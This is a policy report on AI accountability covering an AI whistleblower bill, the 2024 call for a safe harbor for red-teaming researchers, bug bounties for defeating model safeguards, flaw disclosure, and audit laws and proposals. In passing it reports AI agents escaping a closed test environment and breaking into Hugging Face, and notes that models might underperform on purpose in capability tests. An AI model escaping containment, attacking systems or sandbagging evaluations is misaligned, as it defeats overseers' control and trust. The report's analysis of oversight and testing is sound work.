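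Another gap concerns people the company doesn't pay. Gitau and colleagues warn that the bill could miss some evaluators contracted to test frontier models, and Sayidali and colleagues add unpaid academics and volunteer red teamers. If a company closes a tester's account after she finds something embarrassing, a ban on retaliation against employees doesn't protect her. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to cut someone off, but they worry that a company can use the same terms against inconvenient findings.

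Sayidali and colleagues also think that the bill helps too late. It makes a non-disclosure agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but only once she has come forward and has to defend herself. An employee who is still deciding whether to call a regulator may not know that the agreement is void, or may not want to spend years proving it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable.

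Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, merely imposing an agreement that would silence whistleblowers is a violation, so the commission can act before anyone has stayed quiet or been sued. It brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI companies might have let a regulator challenge OpenAI's exit agreements as soon as it saw them, without waiting for Daniel Kokotajlo to risk his savings.

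The remaining problem is that those savings were mostly equity. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and staff often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. The bill lets employees recover double their lost wages, but it doesn't mention a company cancelling shares that an employee has already earned. For the engineer on $200,000 a year, losing $2 million in equity would be far worse than losing a year's salary. A court might include the lost equity in compensatory damages, or might find the value of private shares too speculative. Sayidali and colleagues would settle the question with one sentence naming equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation.

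### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee in May 2025. Soon afterwards, 22 groups urged the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The Great American AI Act, a draft package in the House, also had a whistleblower section.

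Grassley then tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September. This procedure lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote, but a single objection stops it. Senators from both parties blocked several bills this way in the last week before the election campaign, including one to protect children online, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). It is not clear who stopped Grassley's bill, but Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November.

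The defence bill remained the best chance of passing the protections in 2026. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still arguing over additions to the final version, chiefly limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Congress had not yet decided whether to include the whistleblower amendment.

If the amendment fails, the separate bill will lapse when the new Congress takes office in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Bernie Sanders, who said in November that Congress was "way, way, way behind" in protecting the public from AI, is expected to chair the committee that has held the bill since 2025, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

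## What did the 2024 call for a research safe harbor ask for, and what did it get?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who work for an AI company. Many flaws in AI systems are found by outsiders, such as academics, journalists and artists who test a product through an ordinary account. If a company dislikes what they are doing, it can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service.

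*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a March 2024 paper with 23 co-authors, asked AI companies to give good-faith researchers who test their systems a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbor, which is a promise not to lock them out of their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

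### Testing against the rules

A company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models, and violating it also violates the terms of service. These policies are meant to stop misuse, but they also prohibit the tests that would reveal many flaws. For example, testing whether the chatbot in case B encourages self-harm requires the kind of conversation that its policy prohibits. Longpre and colleagues found such rules at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney, among others.

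Outsiders tested the models anyway and found that safeguards worked less well in languages with little training text, that models could leak personal information from their training data, and that GPT-4 would sometimes give instructions for making weapons and drugs. A company team that works mainly in English can easily miss the weaker safeguards in other languages, and Longpre and colleagues doubt that any company's safety staff is large or diverse enough to represent users around the world.

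Some of these outsiders lost their accounts. The artist Reid Southen, who later co-authored the paper, worked with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to show that Midjourney's image generator had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney then added to its terms that if people knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The clause doesn't mention research, but Longpre and colleagues think it deters people from studying whether the system copies artists' work.

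"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" also reports suspensions over public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, though Midjourney suspended the most people. The paper draws on accounts from colleagues, who said the risk affected what people chose to study. Some tested text when images would have been more revealing, or shared their most sensitive findings only with friends. Several companies ran access programmes for researchers, but applicants strongly suspected that knowing someone at the company helped, and some never received an answer.

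Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven companies, looking at the flagship system of each.

| Protection for outside testers | Companies that offered it in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Legal promise for every kind of good-faith research | None |
| Legal promise for security research and some academic safety research | OpenAI |
| Legal promise for security research only | Anthropic and Meta, each with the final say on what counts as good faith |
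| Permission to stress-test the system, with no legal promise | Cohere |
| Detailed account of how the company enforces its usage policy | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Some explanation when the company blocks a request | Google and Inflection |
| A way to appeal | OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney |

The policy comparison is the stronger part of the evidence because anyone could read the same documents. But written policies are a limited guide to how a company behaves, since Midjourney offered appeals and still suspended the most researchers.

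The evidence about researchers' experience comes from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, a sample that Longpre and colleagues concede is skewed. It leaves out people who never started a project because they feared the consequences, so it may understate the problem. But people who have lost an account also have more reason to talk about it than people who had no trouble. Longpre and colleagues withhold the details of most suspensions to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers can't calculate how often companies suspended researchers or check whether any suspension was justified. They also acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

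The threat of a lawsuit was more remote. Longpre and colleagues don't describe any AI company suing an academic tester. Their nearest example is the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, in which OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. But fear of a lawsuit can deter research even if no company files one, and they point to more than 100 researchers who said they had stopped studying the social media platform X because they feared that Elon Musk might sue them.

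### What the companies would promise

The legal safe harbor has four clauses, written for American law:

- The company will not sue under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to get round technical locks on copyrighted works.
- It will treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which lets companies sue people who enter a computer without permission.
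- It will waive any of its own terms that would prohibit the research, but only for that research.
- If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the company will make it known that she was acting in good faith.

The technical safe harbor is softer, because the company promises only "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. It also has four clauses:

- The company will not limit research because the results may be against its interests.
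- It will run an access programme in which independent reviewers judge proposals openly and on time.
- It will offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account.
- It will reinstate researchers whom it has wrongly penalised.

In return, researchers would test only the systems that the company's disclosure policy covers, and avoid disrupting services, destroying data or invading users' privacy. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would stop, report it at once and delete their copies. They would report every flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would break the law.

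Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of the legal promise is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Under their own policies at the time, Meta and Anthropic were the only judges. A company that decides this alone can withdraw its protection when a finding embarrasses it.

The technical promise requires a way to tell researchers from people who want to misuse the system, and Longpre and colleagues suggest two. In the first, a trusted outside body such as a university checks applicants in advance. It shares its own access keys with the researchers it approves and is responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used this approach with the University of Michigan to give academics access to Facebook and Instagram data. In the second, researchers register a plan before they start, with their names, affiliations and the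 sensitive topics they intend to test, and the company reviews their activity afterwards. When its monitoring flags an account, staff compare the account's activity with the plan. A researcher who is still suspended can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within about 30 days.

### What a company can't promise

A company can give up its right to sue researchers, but it cannot stop prosecutors from charging them. In many places it is a crime to create certain images even as a test, so a researcher who checks whether a generator will produce child abuse imagery could break the law if it does. Some violations of hacking and copyright laws are also crimes. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments for clear guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors of their own. Those safe harbors may have to be written into statute to be reliable.

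A company also can't stop other people from suing. If the model in case C breaks into a hospital's computers while a researcher is testing its hacking ability, the developer could tell a court that she followed its rules, but the hospital could still sue her.

The promise would cover only the systems of companies that make it. The firm in case A, which sells hiring software, was not among the seven, and its customers may forbid the fake applications that a researcher would send to see whether the model treats ethnic groups differently. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case about academics who planned to test job websites for discrimination with invented profiles, a US federal judge found that merely breaking a website's terms of service was not a crime under the hacking law. But the ruling doesn't prevent a firm from closing a researcher's account.

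### An idea with several ancestors

Most of the proposed mechanisms come from computer security. Software companies have long published rules under which friendly hackers may look for security flaws and report them, and some pay a reward, known as a bug bounty. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues extended the department's definition of good faith from security flaws to any behaviour that a company's usage policy disallows.

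The legal safe harbor also draws on a 2022 proposal by Alex Abdo and others at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which would protect journalists and academics who study social media platforms. Protection would depend on how people behave, whatever their credentials. Researchers had asked for something like it after Facebook disabled the accounts of a New York University team that was studying political advertising. Chatbots are harder to study than social media because their answers are private and the most prominent models require an account, so the company has more control over who sees what.

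AI ethics advocates contributed the idea that people should be able to report discrimination the way they report a security hole. Joy Buolamwini, whose audits exposed racial and gender bias in facial recognition, founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which published a report on bug bounties for algorithmic harms in 2022. Deborah Raji co-wrote the report. It gave the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a nonprofit that collects reports of AI flaws, hope that voluntary programmes could lead to deeper change, because a company that receives reports of harm has to build the capacity to act on them. The league had also called for legal protection for outside auditors, as Longpre and colleagues noted when they announced their proposal.

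The safety camp proposed structured access, in which a developer keeps a model on its own computers and lets selected people use it under conditions. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager (2023), writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the idea to outside researchers. Independent reviewers would choose which researchers got deeper access than the public, through a dedicated channel. This arrangement suits people who fear that a dangerous model can never be recalled once it is released.

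The Knight Institute's approach lets anyone test a system and judges their behaviour afterwards, while structured access judges people before they begin. Longpre and colleagues used the first approach for the legal promise, but their technical promise relies heavily on vetting. For example, they would have a company consider, among other factors, whether the account belongs to someone at a recognised academic or research institution. Southen, an independent artist, might have failed that test. So might a community group investigating why a benefits system keeps rejecting its members, the kind of tester the ethics camp most wants to include.

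### Who signed the letter

The letter launched on 5 March 2024 with more than 150 signatories and went to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney. Computerworld reported that the signatories included professors from MIT and Ivy League universities, executives from Mozilla and Hugging Face, and Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Subhabrata Majumdar, ARVA's president, also signed. The Washington Post named Raji, the investigative journalist Julia Angwin, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, among the signatories.

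These people come from computer science, journalism, law and public policy, and several work on harms that concern AI ethics advocates. None of those named is known mainly for work on loss of control. Mearian's account of the letter mentions bias, alleged copyright infringement and sexual images made without consent.

The paper covers more of the safety camp's concerns. Its list of risks runs from hate speech and privacy leaks to weapons of mass destruction, and it cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper on severe risks from advanced models. Its acknowledgments include Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who both work on technical AI safety. But the drafters were mostly academics who evaluate AI systems and belong to neither camp. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, had warned in 2023 that the pause letter would give companies a reason to restrict access to their models.

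The same safe harbor clause protects a researcher testing a model for racial bias and one testing whether it will help make a bioweapon. The letter is therefore better evidence that both camps could accept the demand than that they organised together to make it.

### Would it help people who want to cause harm?

Longpre and colleagues answer the objection that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher by making protection depend on what the person did. Someone who broke the law, or who published a dangerous flaw without reporting it first, would lose it. They add that the present rules deter academics who depend on their accounts but not criminals, who don't mind breaking the terms of service.

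This reply is convincing for the legal promise, because a company's promise not to sue good-faith researchers would give a fraudster almost nothing. He would have to prove his good faith in court, and the police could still arrest him.

It works less well for the technical promise. Companies suspend accounts to stop harm before it happens, and a 30-day review may come too late if someone has already extracted instructions for making a toxin. Registering a plan in advance reduces that risk, though a patient attacker might also register, or steal a researcher's access key. Longpre and colleagues accept that the definition of good faith may have to change as models create new risks, and that their proposal needs to engage more with counterarguments and provide more evidence on the trade-offs.

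A tester who gets a chatbot to produce racist text has harmed nobody, and a company loses little by leaving her account open while it checks who she is. With a model that can help design a pathogen, one mistake could be irreversible. A company could reasonably give anyone wide freedom to test for less harmful flaws, such as racist output, and require vetting to test for dangerous ones, such as help with pathogens. But research on the safety camp's concerns would then be more tightly controlled than research on the ethics camp's, and many of the people best placed to do that safety research already work for the companies or with their permission.

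The 90-day delay before publication comes from software security, where it gives a company time to repair the fault. An AI developer may not be able to repair a weakness that comes from how it trained the model, and other companies' models may have the same weakness. Publishing after 90 days could therefore help attackers as much as it helps the public.

### What the companies did

The leading AI companies had already pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, and OpenAI had written in its publication policy that it was important for the wider world to be able to evaluate its products. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI to ask how this fitted with its usage policy but got no reply. In a June 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, some of the same authors concluded that few of the companies had kept the White House pledge.

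OpenAI made the clearest change. In late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the proposal and before it was public, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". No other company in the comparison offered as much, but the wording left unclear whether a journalist's or an artist's work could count as academic research, and whether bias counted as a safety problem. The other companies made no immediate promise in response to the letter.

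Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported in a February 2025 brief that none of seven top developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The brief builds on the 2024 paper, so it is not an independent measure of what had changed since then.

Companies have since been more willing to invite testers than to protect independent researchers. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for ways to defeat its safeguards in fields such as biological weapons and hacking, at first only to invited participants. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to vetted applicants who could defeat GPT-5's safeguards on biology, and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes reward people who look for catastrophic risks, which matter most to AI safety advocates. They do little for someone who wants to publish a study of bias, and the non-disclosure agreement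 prevents others from checking the results.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, tried to create a common standard. HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January, setting out the authorisation and legal protection that an organisation gives people who test its AI systems. The framework extends a safe harbor for security research that HackerOne introduced in 2022. According to CyberScoop, it also covers researchers who study unintended behaviour and AI safety.

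Under HackerOne's rules for the older framework, research done for extortion is not in good faith, and researchers should ask before doing anything borderline. If they and the company still disagree, both should look to common practice in security research. This would help less with AI, because researchers had told Longpre and colleagues that they had no shared norms about what to test, when to notify a company and how much to publish.

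HackerOne can't make anyone adopt the new framework. The older one spread widely among software companies, which wanted hackers to find their security holes. A company has less reason to welcome a study showing that its chatbot reproduces artists' work or favours one ethnic group, which could lead to a lawsuit.

### From protecting researchers to handling their reports

A safe harbor lets a researcher report a flaw, but it doesn't oblige the company to act on it. In March 2025 a larger group, again including Longpre and Klyman, addressed this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper, which the Knight Institute announced, has 34 authors who work in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy.

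The 2025 paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" made three proposals. Researchers would use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules while testing. Companies that offer general-purpose AI would run disclosure programmes covering many kinds of flaw, with safe harbors for people who report them. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

The shared system matters because many companies build on the same few models, and models from different developers often have the same weakness. Suppose a researcher finds that the chatbot in case B responds to despair by encouraging self-harm. If she tells only the developer, it may correct its own app while a counselling service that uses the same model hears nothing. Other developers may never learn that they should test for it. Software engineers solved a similar problem decades ago with public catalogues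 of known vulnerabilities.

Like the 2024 proposal, the scheme depends on companies choosing to take part. Neither a form nor a catalogue forces a company to fix the problems it learns about.

### What the law provides

American researchers have sought exemptions from Section 1201 of US copyright law, which the Copyright Office can recommend every three years. Security researchers had already won one when Jonathan Weiss petitioned in 2023 for a similar exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused it in October 2024 on the office's recommendation.

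The Copyright Office refused an exemption from Section 1201 but accepted that the research was important. It found that most of the obstacles came from companies' terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not remove, and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. Its reasoning still gave researchers a useful argument if a company accused them of breaking copyright locks, though a court could disagree and the decision did nothing to prevent account suspensions.

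The Justice Department's 2022 policy on hacking prosecutions also gives researchers limited protection. It concerns security research, so it may not cover someone who studies bias or self-harm. The department can revise it without a vote in Congress, and it doesn't bind the states or prevent a private lawsuit.

The California Report recommended safe harbors for independent evaluators in 2025. Bommasani worked on both that report and the 2024 proposal. But SB 53 contains no such protection, and large developers can choose the outside assessors they like.

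Britain has gone further on one narrow subject. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child abuse imagery. Under existing law, a developer that tested a model before release risked committing the offence it was trying to prevent. Only a government could solve this problem, which is why Longpre and colleagues had said that company promises would not be enough. The amendment protects designated testers but gives independent academics no general right to run the same tests.

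### The European Union

The closest match to the two promises requested in 2024 is in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable models to look for systemic risks after release. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing the results.

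The evaluators must meet conditions that resemble the duties in the 2024 proposal. They may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data or endanger public safety, and they must follow the company's disclosure policy. That policy may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, much less than the 90 days usual in security research.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code, and Meta refused. Its safety chapter applies only to the most powerful general models, and companies choose evaluators by criteria they publish themselves. It would not help a researcher who wanted to study the hiring model in case A.

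The EU's Digital Services Act is more useful to the ethics camp. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. Researchers can request internal data from these companies to study systemic risks, which include effects on fundamental rights, elections, children, and physical and mental health. A national regulator vets the applicants, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

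Unlike a safe harbor, the act doesn't let the company choose whether to cooperate. If a regulator approves a request, the platform has to provide the data or persuade the regulator to change the request, and refusing can lead to a fine. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The act gives researchers data but no general permission to test AI models, and it covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a platform or search engine. If the Commission designated the chatbot in case B, a vetted psychologist could request data on how often users in distress received harmful answers, which she could not learn by testing through her own account. The hiring firm in case A would almost certainly be too small to be designated.

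None of these measures gives uninvited researchers access to a model before its release. Longpre and colleagues deliberately limited their proposal to released systems because those already affected millions of people. By the summer of 2026, some of the most worrying behaviour was happening inside the companies. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in Science, Holz credited OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing their models' break-ins but pointed out that outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI gave them access.

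## Do the two camps want the same thing from an audit?

Both camps ask for audits, but they often have different arrangements in mind. An auditor's job includes judging a company's safeguards, which METR and Redwood Research agreed not to do for OpenAI when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

In an internal audit, a company's own staff examine its systems, while in a commissioned audit the company hires an outside firm to do so. An independent audit, in the strict sense, is done by someone who has no contract with the company, such as a journalist or an academic. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reserves the term "third-party" for this last kind. Writers in the safety camp often use it for commissioned audits too, provided that the auditor has no conflict of interest.

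Any audit needs a standard, access, independence and consequences, whoever does it. In case A, the standard might be the largest gap the law allows between ethnic groups' pass rates. Without a standard, an auditor can describe the hiring model but can't fail it. She needs access to at least the records of who applied and whom the model rejected. She needs enough independence that a bad finding won't lose her the next contract. And the law has to attach a penalty or a remedy to a bad finding, or the firm can ignore it.

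### Audits that nobody invited

The ethics camp's best-known audit came from outside the companies it tested. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that the three companies named in the first study had all released new versions, which cut errors on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women.

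The companies might have improved anyway, but the contrast suggests that public embarrassment helped. No law required them to act, and the auditors needed only a product that anyone could use.

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, compared audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, civil society groups, academics and consultancies, and found that only some led to accountability. They attribute the difference to the design of the audits and the institutions around them. A well-designed audit can therefore achieve nothing if no regulator, court or newspaper takes it up.

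Costanza-Chock and her colleagues catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in the auditing field, surveyed 152 people and interviewed 10. They recommend that the law require independent audits against clear standards and the publication of key findings. They also want companies to tell people when an algorithm is used to evaluate them, and auditors to involve the people a system is most likely to harm. In case A, rejected applicants would help decide what the auditor looks for.

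*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines how audits work in finance, environmental protection and health. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable for an algorithm, and that much depends on who picks the auditors, who supervises them and what must happen when they find a problem. New York City had already passed a law that would test this conclusion.

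### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the closest thing to an audit law for automated hiring tools. An employer may not use such a tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The main test is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. In the earlier example, the hiring model passed 95 percent of majority applicants and 45 percent of minority applicants. If those were all the applicants, the impact ratio for minority applicants would be 45/95, or 0.47. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city law requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not require it to stop using the tool,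 though an applicant could use the figure in a discrimination suit.

The ratio also misses some failures. A model that passed 45 percent of each group would score a perfect 1, even if it chose among the minority applicants at random. The city's rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which may be the group most at risk. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that employers may also exclude data from certain periods if they disclose it, and that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the tool and how to interpret their findings. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) raise similar doubts in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Their firm, Eticas, built software to help employers comply and ran into problems with the impact ratio, the range of groups covered and the reliability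 of the data.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check whether employers had posted the required documents, searching as a job seeker would. Of the 391 employers the students checked, 18 (4.6 percent) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3 percent) had posted a notice to candidates.

The study can't show how many of the employers that posted no audit broke the law. Local Law 144 applies only to tools that replace human judgement or heavily influence it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that posts nothing may be hiding a bad result or may have concluded that the law doesn't apply to it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results didn't publish them, although good tools would produce the same pattern.

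The city did little to check for violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while his auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

Local Law 144 requires independent auditors, who cannot have a financial interest in the employer or have helped build the tool. But the employer or the software vendor chooses and pays them, so Costanza-Chock and her colleagues would class these audits as commissioned.

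### How the safety camp came to auditing

Safety researchers started from a different worry, that a model might be able to do serious harm without its makers knowing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm, for example by hacking or by helping to make a weapon, and an alignment evaluation tests whether it would tend to. To test hacking, evaluators put a model in a closed environment with computers to attack and record how far it gets. OpenAI was running a test of this kind when its agents got out of the closed environment.

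A high score shows that the danger is real. A low score is harder to interpret, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools, and a capable model might underperform on purpose. The test also has no built-in threshold for how much hacking ability is too much, so each company sets one under its own safety framework.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning such tests into proper audits. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. He and his nearly 50 co-authors want auditors to verify what a frontier developer claims about safety and security, and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor would examine the whole company, including unreleased models, computer security and how managers make safety decisions. A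 model that passes every test can still be dangerous if anyone can steal it, or if nobody in the company has the authority to delay a release.

They sort audits into four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one particular system.
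- **Level 2** adds more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of risks across the whole company.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At the top level an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second level soon for the most advanced developers. By their scale, then, no audit today could rule out that a company was lying about something important. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since a company may alter its model within days of an audit.

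Brundage and colleagues cite some evidence that outside testing works: government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found faults that the developers then fixed. But they don't know of an AI audit regime that has worked at scale, and they admit that the one they propose could become a box-ticking exercise. Audits in New York City had already come close to that.

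### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor with black-box access can only question a system and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this misses too much. White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's internal calculations and retrain it to uncover hidden capabilities. What they call outside-the-box access lets the auditor read the training data, the documentation and the company's own test results. They want every audit report to state which kind of access the auditor had, so that readers can judge how far to trust an audit that finds no problems.

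All three test cases support them. In case A, an auditor could find a gap by sending the hiring model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, but the training data might show her that the model learned it from past managers' decisions. In case B, the developer's logs would show her more than her own test conversations, and in case C, she would have no model to question without the company's help.

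The argument therefore suits both camps, but the people who made it come mostly from one. The paper's 21 authors include staff of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, as well as Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute behind the pause letter. Many of the others were at MIT or Harvard. None worked for DAIR, the AI Now Institute or the Algorithmic Justice League. The same is true of *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose authors again include Casper, along with Charlotte Stix, who in 2021 proposed that the camps cooperate without settling their differences.

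The camps differ on how much confidentiality to accept in return for deeper access. A company that shows an auditor its weights and security arrangements will want her to keep them confidential. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and suggest that some auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. In the 2018 audit of facial analysis, by contrast, the auditors had little access but complete freedom to publish.

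### Where the two audits part

The table compares what each camp's leading proposals ask for. Individual researchers in either camp may want something else.

| | Ethics camp | Safety camp |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A product in use and its effects on particular groups | A frontier developer as a whole, including its unreleased models |
| Standard | Anti-discrimination law and the harms that affected people report | The company's own safety claims and policies, the law and industry practice |
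| Auditor | Anyone competent who has no contract with the company, with a role for those at risk | Accredited specialists with deep access and a duty of confidentiality |
| Publicity | Key findings open to public scrutiny | A public summary, with the full report for the board and sometimes a regulator |
| Remedy | Correction or withdrawal of the product, legal action by regulators or victims | Repairs before harm occurs, loss of customers or insurance, in some proposals a blocked release |

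The safety camp's audit doesn't cover Case A. Brundage and colleagues include only companies that develop frontier AI, and say that firms further down the supply chain need their own checks. They limit the audit this way because fixing a frontier model improves every product built on it, but that doesn't help with a small hiring firm that has its own model.

Case C is the reverse. Even a safe harbor wouldn't help the uninvited outsiders the ethics camp relies on, because an auditor would have to be inside the company. She also could not safely publish everything she learned there.

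The two audits overlap in case B. One of the four kinds of risk in *Frontier AI Auditing* is harm that grows out of how people use AI, such as addiction and "facilitation of self-harm". Auditors from either camp could ask for the chatbot's logs and for proof that its safeguards work, but they would differ over who should see the findings. Ethics advocates would want the injured man to be able to read them and use them in court, while a confidential report to the board could get the chatbot fixed without him ever hearing about it.

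Both camps also want someone to check the auditors. Raji et al. and Brundage et al. cite the same precedent, the board that Congress created after the Enron fraud to supervise accounting firms.

Both camps also worry that auditors depend on the companies that pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors regularly reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI systems are harder to recheck than factory emissions, but Brundage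 and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

### Illinois: an annual audit for the largest developers

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. It largely copies California's SB 53 and applies to the same class of large developers. Each developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies.

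The auditor may see any material she reasonably needs. She must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describe and explain any serious departures, and assess the company's internal controls. She must also disclose her methods and any conflicts of interest. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days and send them to the state's attorney general and emergency agency. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

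The safety camp's audit mainly tests whether a developer has followed its own framework for catastrophic risk. In case C, an auditor could check whether the company had followed its own rules for using dangerous models internally, though perhaps months after the break-in. The audit would do little for the man in case B and nothing for the applicants in case A.

SB 315 also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had decades to write such standards, but those for AI auditing barely exist. Four technology and business groups told California lawmakers that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules of conduct. They had an interest in saying so, but Brundage and colleagues also describe the standards as nascent.

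### California: rules for auditors, but no audit

California tried to regulate the auditors first. AB 1405 requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the main conditions, which bar auditors from negotiating for a job with a company they are auditing, taking on a client in which they have a stake, or punishing whistleblowers. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the registry. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law dropped that rule.

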